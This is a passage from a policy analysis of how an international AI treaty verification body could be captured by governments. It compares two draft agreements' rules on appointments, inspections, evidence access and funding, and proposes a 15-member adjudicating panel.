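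Most of the people able to judge a training run work for the companies that do the training. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff and suggest that a few hundred of them matter most. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Even the best-paid inspector could almost quadruple their salary by taking a job at the bottom of the engineers' range. The hope of such a job is reason enough to stay on good terms with a company, even if nobody offers a bribe. The OPCW already loses expertise because it limits employment to seven years, and the same limit at an AI inspectorate would regularly leave inspectors looking for work at the companies they had inspected.

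The evidence is also harder to share. Several laboratories can analyse dust from Turquzabad without learning how to build a centrifuge. A training run leaves code, data and logs on the inspected company's machines, and a rival would gain a great deal by copying them. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, inspectors "may not remove electronic storage devices or data from the training facility". Harack and colleagues describe human assessors who would work inside a secure building and send out one bit per judgment, a yes or no. This protects secrets, but outsiders can't re-analyse a "yes", so they couldn't tell a captured assessor's answer from an honest one.

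AI inspectors would also have to rely on judgment more than chemical weapons inspectors do. Sarin is either in a sample or not, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe, whereas an AI inspector may have to decide whether a capability is dangerous. The researchers expect AI capabilities to change every six to 24 months, so the rules would need frequent revision. When waiting would be a security risk, both drafts let the Director-General change the training thresholds and the boundaries of banned research immediately, for thirty days. Someone who controlled the Director-General could use this power to make a breach legal for that period.

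Some features of AI make it easier to inspect. Large training runs need thousands of expensive chips, which come from a few factories. An inspector can repeat a computation, and both sides can read a testing program before it runs. These checks provide something close to "hard" evidence, which whoever captures the verification body can hide but not easily forge. But much of the technology is unfinished, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that a determined state could probably get around chip-based and sensor-based checks until researchers make substantial progress on them.

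### The same inspections under two sets of rulers

The agreement that the United States and China would lead has an Executive Council with those two governments as its first members. The annotated treaty has a council of 15 governments, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, under a conference of all parties.

| Task | US–China agreement | Annotated treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
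| Appointing the Director-General | Both governments must agree | Two thirds of the council |
| Removal | "The Executive Council can recall the Director-General" | The same sentence, with a two-thirds vote |
| Access for a challenge inspection | "requires approval by consensus of the Executive Council" | "requires approval by a majority of the Executive Council" |
| Money | Council members pay | All parties pay, on a scale derived from the UN's |
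| Evidence on declared training | The technical body "does not filter or withhold information from the U.S. and PRC" | The agency keeps it unless it finds a violation |
| Default for a reported training run | No run without written approval from American and Chinese inspectors | No reply in 30 days "constitutes approval" |
| Default for an accusation | No finding unless both governments agree | No finding without a majority |
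| Repair of a captured body | No clause | No clause |

Neither draft lists grounds for dismissing the Director-General or provides for a hearing. José Bustani lost his job at the OPCW because of the same gap. Under the US–China agreement, neither government could dismiss the Director-General alone, but either could limit a Director-General to one four-year term by refusing to renew it for the second term allowed. Neither draft lets a Director-General stay on until a successor is appointed, so a government could also keep the post empty, as the United States did with seats on the WTO's Appellate Body.

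The annotated treaty requires a two-thirds vote to remove a Director-General but doesn't specify whether that means two thirds of all 15 members or only of those who vote. Because the quorum is ten, seven votes might be enough instead of ten. The same ambiguity applies to a finding of breach, which six governments might be able to make at a poorly attended meeting.

Both drafts give the host 24 hours to admit a challenge inspection. Scher and colleagues say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reversed its default. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it, and the accused state may not vote. Under their agreement, the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. Both drafts also require the inspected state to approve the team, with no limit on refusals, so a state could reject the most knowledgeable inspectors,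 as Iran did in 2023. Having states approve lists of inspectors in advance would prevent some last-minute refusals.

The US–China agreement protects evidence much better than the annotated treaty does. If the technical body hid a violation, American and Chinese analysts would still have the raw data and could see it. Under the annotated treaty, outsiders receive information about a declared training run only after the agency has decided that the run breaks the rules. An agency controlled by an inspected party would never decide that, so nobody else could check its work. A party could also benefit from an agency with too few staff to respond, because a run is approved by default after 30 days. The agency can extend that period as often as it likes, but it needs staff to send the notice.

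The annotated treaty's wider funding base is safer than a budget split equally between the United States and China. If one of the two countries stopped paying, a reserve equal to half a year's spending would last a year. The treaty's council would also set a minimum and maximum share for each party.

Both drafts allow some penalties without a finding of breach. Article XII lets any party take "Protective Actions", up to military strikes on AI hardware, when it has credible evidence of a serious violation. Capturing the verifier would therefore not guarantee a violator's safety, but a rival could also attack a compliant state without capturing anyone. The council reviews each action afterwards, but in the US–China agreement the government that ordered the strike could veto any criticism of it.

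The drafts handle withdrawal better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. They require a state to give 12 months' notice instead of three, and during that time to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. This closes the legal gap that North Korea exploited, though inspectors still couldn't remove the chips by force.

Neither draft specifies who would decide whether the verifier had been captured. An amendment to the US–China agreement takes effect once the two governments agree, so they could fix the technical body quickly, but they could also rewrite the agreement for everyone else. Every party must accept an amendment to the annotated treaty, so whoever had captured the verifier would need only one friendly state to block a fix.

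A designer could improve on both drafts by combining the shared raw data of the US–China agreement with a council in which nobody has a veto.

### Proposals that leave the institution open

The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues compares direct inspection with an indirect system in which an international body checks only whether national regulators are doing their job. It "does not take a stance on whether an international institution is desirable". Inspected states will tend to prefer the indirect system because it protects their secrets, but it would also be easier to capture, since a government usually has more control over its own regulator than over a foreign inspector.

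The report's main institutional idea is a neutral data centre, perhaps in a third country, that both sides would inspect and guard. They could run tests there on each other's models without seeing the models. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave without the consent of both. Each side might also keep the right to wipe the machines if it feared an attack, but it could then destroy evidence against itself. A treaty should count an unexplained wipe as a denial of access and require a protected copy of the evidence to be kept elsewhere.

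Harack and colleagues find the same problem in systems that would allow chips to run only with a licence. If several parties hold keys and all must sign, "all key holders are implicitly veto holders". They also suggest banning human assessors from working for any state or major AI company for some years after they leave the job, which would remove much of the temptation to please a future employer. The inspectorate would have to pay assessors extra for this restriction, because few experts would accept it on an inspector's salary.

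*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent ways to detect violations:

1. Security features inside the chips.
2. Devices that intercept the data passing between chips.
3. Sensors that measure such things as power use.
4. Whistleblower programmes.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. National intelligence.

Someone who wanted to hide a violation might have to defeat all six verification layers. But protection against capture depends on who receives the results. If they all went to one office, capturing that office would be enough. Intelligence and whistleblowers are the most useful layers against capture, because a government or an employee can go to other governments if the office ignores them. The paper suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement that works through the verification equipment.

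The paper also describes how a verifier could respond to ambiguous evidence. It could ask for clarification, investigate one site more closely, use more intrusive methods, or have the suspect machines switched off during the inquiry. Governments could also impose a partial penalty, so that a state can't build up a large violation from many small, ambiguous ones.

The Uppsala team's inspectorate would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, then carry out on-site inspections. Its most original part is a set of "automatic compute-anomaly triggers that bypass the state-accusation bottleneck". These would remove the need for one government to accuse another, which left the chemical weapons treaty's challenge inspections unused.

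Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open how to staff the body, how to set the triggers and how access would work. The triggers deserve the most care. If a state had 500 monitored facilities, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm in any month, there would be about 60 false alarms a year, three times the 20 challenge inspections that the two treaty drafts allow in one state's territory. A state might also cause harmless anomalies to use up the limit. Someone who could quietly raise the trigger level would have captured the body without changing any of its reports, so the treaty should publish the method for setting the level, even if the exact number stays secret.

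### A panel of 15

The rules below are one attempt to combine the better clauses with the safeguards from earlier cases. They assume a treaty with many parties, including the United States and China. The panel would decide whether a party had breached the treaty, and a separate inspectorate under a chief inspector would gather the evidence.

| Question | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Who chooses the members? | The United States names three, China names three, the other parties elect six, and an outside authority, such as the head of an international arbitration body, names three |
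| How long do they serve? | One six-year term; five seats fall vacant every two years |
| How do they start and leave? | They take office automatically and stay for up to a year if there is no successor; only an outside tribunal can remove them |
| Who is the chief inspector? | Someone with ten of the panel's 15 votes, for a single five-year term and with the same protection from removal |
| Who sees the data? | The panel, the United States and China receive all of it |
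| What is the quorum? | Nine for ordinary business; findings need a fixed number of votes, so absence has the same effect as not voting |
| Who votes on the United States or China? | Only the nine members whom neither government named |
| How many votes decide? | Six of the nine confirm a breach; five overturn it |
| What happens by default? | The chief inspector's finding stands, with reversible penalties only, and lapses after a year unless the inspector renews it |

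The five seats that fall vacant together would be one American, one Chinese, two elected and one from the outside authority. Each party other than the United States and China would cast one vote, and the top two candidates would win the elected seats. If these parties split into two blocs, a bloc would need more than two thirds of the votes to win both seats, so a bloc with 60% would win one and its opponents the other. These elections can't deadlock, so no government can keep the elected seats empty by withholding agreement.

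In cases about either country, American and Chinese members would question witnesses and publish dissents but would not vote. Excluding only the accuser and the accused would let Washington keep its three votes by asking an ally to accuse China.

The attacks from the earlier cases have mixed results.

| Attack | Earlier case | Result against this panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filling seats before losing an election | Poland, 2015 | Each power gets one seat every two years, whoever governs |
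| Refusing to seat members | Poland, 2015 | Fails, because members start automatically |
| Raising the quorum | Poland, 2015 | Fails unless the parties amend the treaty |
| Leaving seats empty | WTO, 2017–19 | The power loses its own voice, and the other members carry on |
| Dismissing members | El Salvador, 2021; OPCW, 2002 | Fails unless the captor also controls the tribunal |
| Letting the mandate expire | Syria, 2017 | Fails, because there is no expiry date |
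| Withholding money | OPCW, 2002 | Works slowly |
| Supplying slanted intelligence | UNSCOM, 1996–98 | The rival can answer it from the raw data, but other states can't check who is right |
| Expelling the inspectors | North Korea, 2002 | Produces a quick finding but doesn't stop the violation |
| Winning over the voters | IAEA Board, 2004 | Works with more than two thirds of the other parties |

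If the United States and China each paid a fifth of the budget and one of them stopped, a reserve equal to half a year's budget would cover the shortfall for two and a half years. If both stopped, it would last 15 months. Both might well stop together if they decided to end the treaty, and no funding rule could save the panel then.

The chief inspector is an obvious target, since one captured person could keep quiet about a breach. But the rival power would hold the same data and could bring the case to the panel, where five of the nine voting members could order a second team to look again. The inspected party would need to control both the chief inspector and five panel members to suppress the case. If it had an independent 20% chance of controlling each member, its chance of controlling five or more would be only about 2%. That figure is too low, because the same governments elect six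 of the nine and could be won over together.

An allied bloc with more than two thirds of the other parties could win all six elected seats over six years. Those members could overturn any finding against their patron, and could confirm a false finding against its rival if the chief inspector had issued it. However, choosing a chief inspector takes ten votes, and the patron's three members and the six elected ones would have only nine, so the other side could still block their candidate. If the panel could not agree, the outside authority would name an interim chief, so that authority would need protection as well.

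Denial of access is a more serious weakness in AI inspection than in nuclear inspection because a breach could take so little time. A state with 10,000 H100s running at half speed would reach the 10^24 limit in a little over two days. Both drafts give a state five days just to clarify a concern. The chief inspector should therefore be able to order the shutdown of a suspect cluster on the first day, and a refusal should count as a breach. This power helps only with clusters the inspectors know about. To find hidden ones, the panel depends on tracking chips from the factory, intelligence and whistleblowers.

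### Would the great powers accept it?

Trump's speech to the General Assembly suggests that the United States would refuse to let a foreign panel judge it. His government prefers voluntary arrangements, such as its accord with AI companies. China has said it wants stronger rules, but it has not offered to accept a foreign panel's judgment either. A treaty without both countries would leave out most of the relevant computing power.

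Scher and colleagues gave the two governments a veto for this reason, writing that decision-making power "reflects the underlying geopolitical realities". They would rather have a treaty that the two powers can block than no treaty, which is reasonable if those are the only options. But the United States, Russia and China all joined a chemical weapons treaty under which none of them can veto a challenge inspection. They probably found this easier to accept because nobody was likely to demand such an inspection. Their example still shows that a great power can give up its veto over inspections when its rivals do the same.

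If the powers insist on a veto, it would do less harm over severe penalties than over inspections. The public finding would survive a veto on penalties, and other governments could act on it on their own, whereas blocking inspections would leave them no finding to act on. Russia and China, for example, opposed the IAEA Board's referral of Iran and can block new sanctions, but they could not stop the finding from being recorded.

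A treaty could also begin with a smaller task. Amodei suggested to the Security Council that countries start with narrow agreements that all can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Scher and colleagues also describe a staged route that begins with transparency measures. Governments would accept an independent panel more easily while little was at stake. Weak rules on appointment and removal would be hard to change once the panel had power over governments, though governments might be tempted to settle for them at the start.

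### Could two rivals simply check each other?

In most two-party treaties, each side inspects the other, and the American inspectors at Votkinsk did not need a panel. American inspectors have a strong incentive to catch China cheating, and Chinese inspectors have the same incentive to catch the United States. Scher and colleagues rely heavily on this incentive, since each government runs its own verification effort with the same data. That may be enough for a treaty between only those two countries.

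Having rivals inspect each other works less well once other countries join. Rivals can have a common interest, for example in ignoring each other's small violations while enforcing the limits strictly against everyone else. Under the US–China agreement, the two countries could also change the limits together. A third country would have no inspectors of its own and no neutral judge. If the United States and China accused each other of violations, the third country would have to decide whom to believe, possibly after one had bombed the other's data centre.

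Mutual checking also depends on cooperation. Satellites can't reliably show what another state is computing, so each power has to let the other's inspectors in, and will sometimes object to an inspection. Someone then has to decide whether the objection is fair. A sensible arrangement is for the two powers to do most of the checking of each other, and for a panel to settle their disputes and inspect everyone else.

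### The right to contest a finding

The Alva Myrdal Centre, which reviewed 128 arms control agreements, argues that monitoring has grown faster than the inspected party's right to contest the results. If so, adding sensors, triggers and inspectors to a treaty may make a captured verifier more dangerous.

The two AI drafts fit that pattern. They provide for continuous inspection of data centres, interviews with researchers, protection and asylum for whistleblowers, and up to 20 challenge inspections a year. Article XI gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself, but no right to see the evidence, have a different team repeat the test, or appeal to anyone outside the council. Under Article II, unauthorised AI development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A company that miscounted its operations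 would therefore be suspected from the start of the worst violation in the treaty.

Automatic triggers and yes-or-no tests would make a mistaken finding of breach harder to correct, because the accused state would have no accuser to question and no detailed result to dispute. Iran, by contrast, could offer the IAEA its own explanation for the uranium particles, and outsiders could judge whether it was credible.

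A state accused before the 15-member panel should get the data behind the finding, a retest by a team that had no part in the first test, and a hearing within 30 days. If the data would reveal how an intelligence service works, an independent advocate with security clearance could see it on the state's behalf. The panel should publish its reasons. Before inspectors start using a new monitoring method, the treaty should set out how a state can challenge the method's results.

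A guilty state would use these rights to stall. This is less damaging when the suspect cluster is already off and the temporary penalties are in force, because delay then hurts the accused. But delay would hurt an innocent company just as much, and the shutdown might last for months, so the treaty should compensate a company if the panel overturns the finding. The money should come from a separate fund, because an inspectorate that had to pay for its own mistakes might decide that reporting a breach was too expensive.
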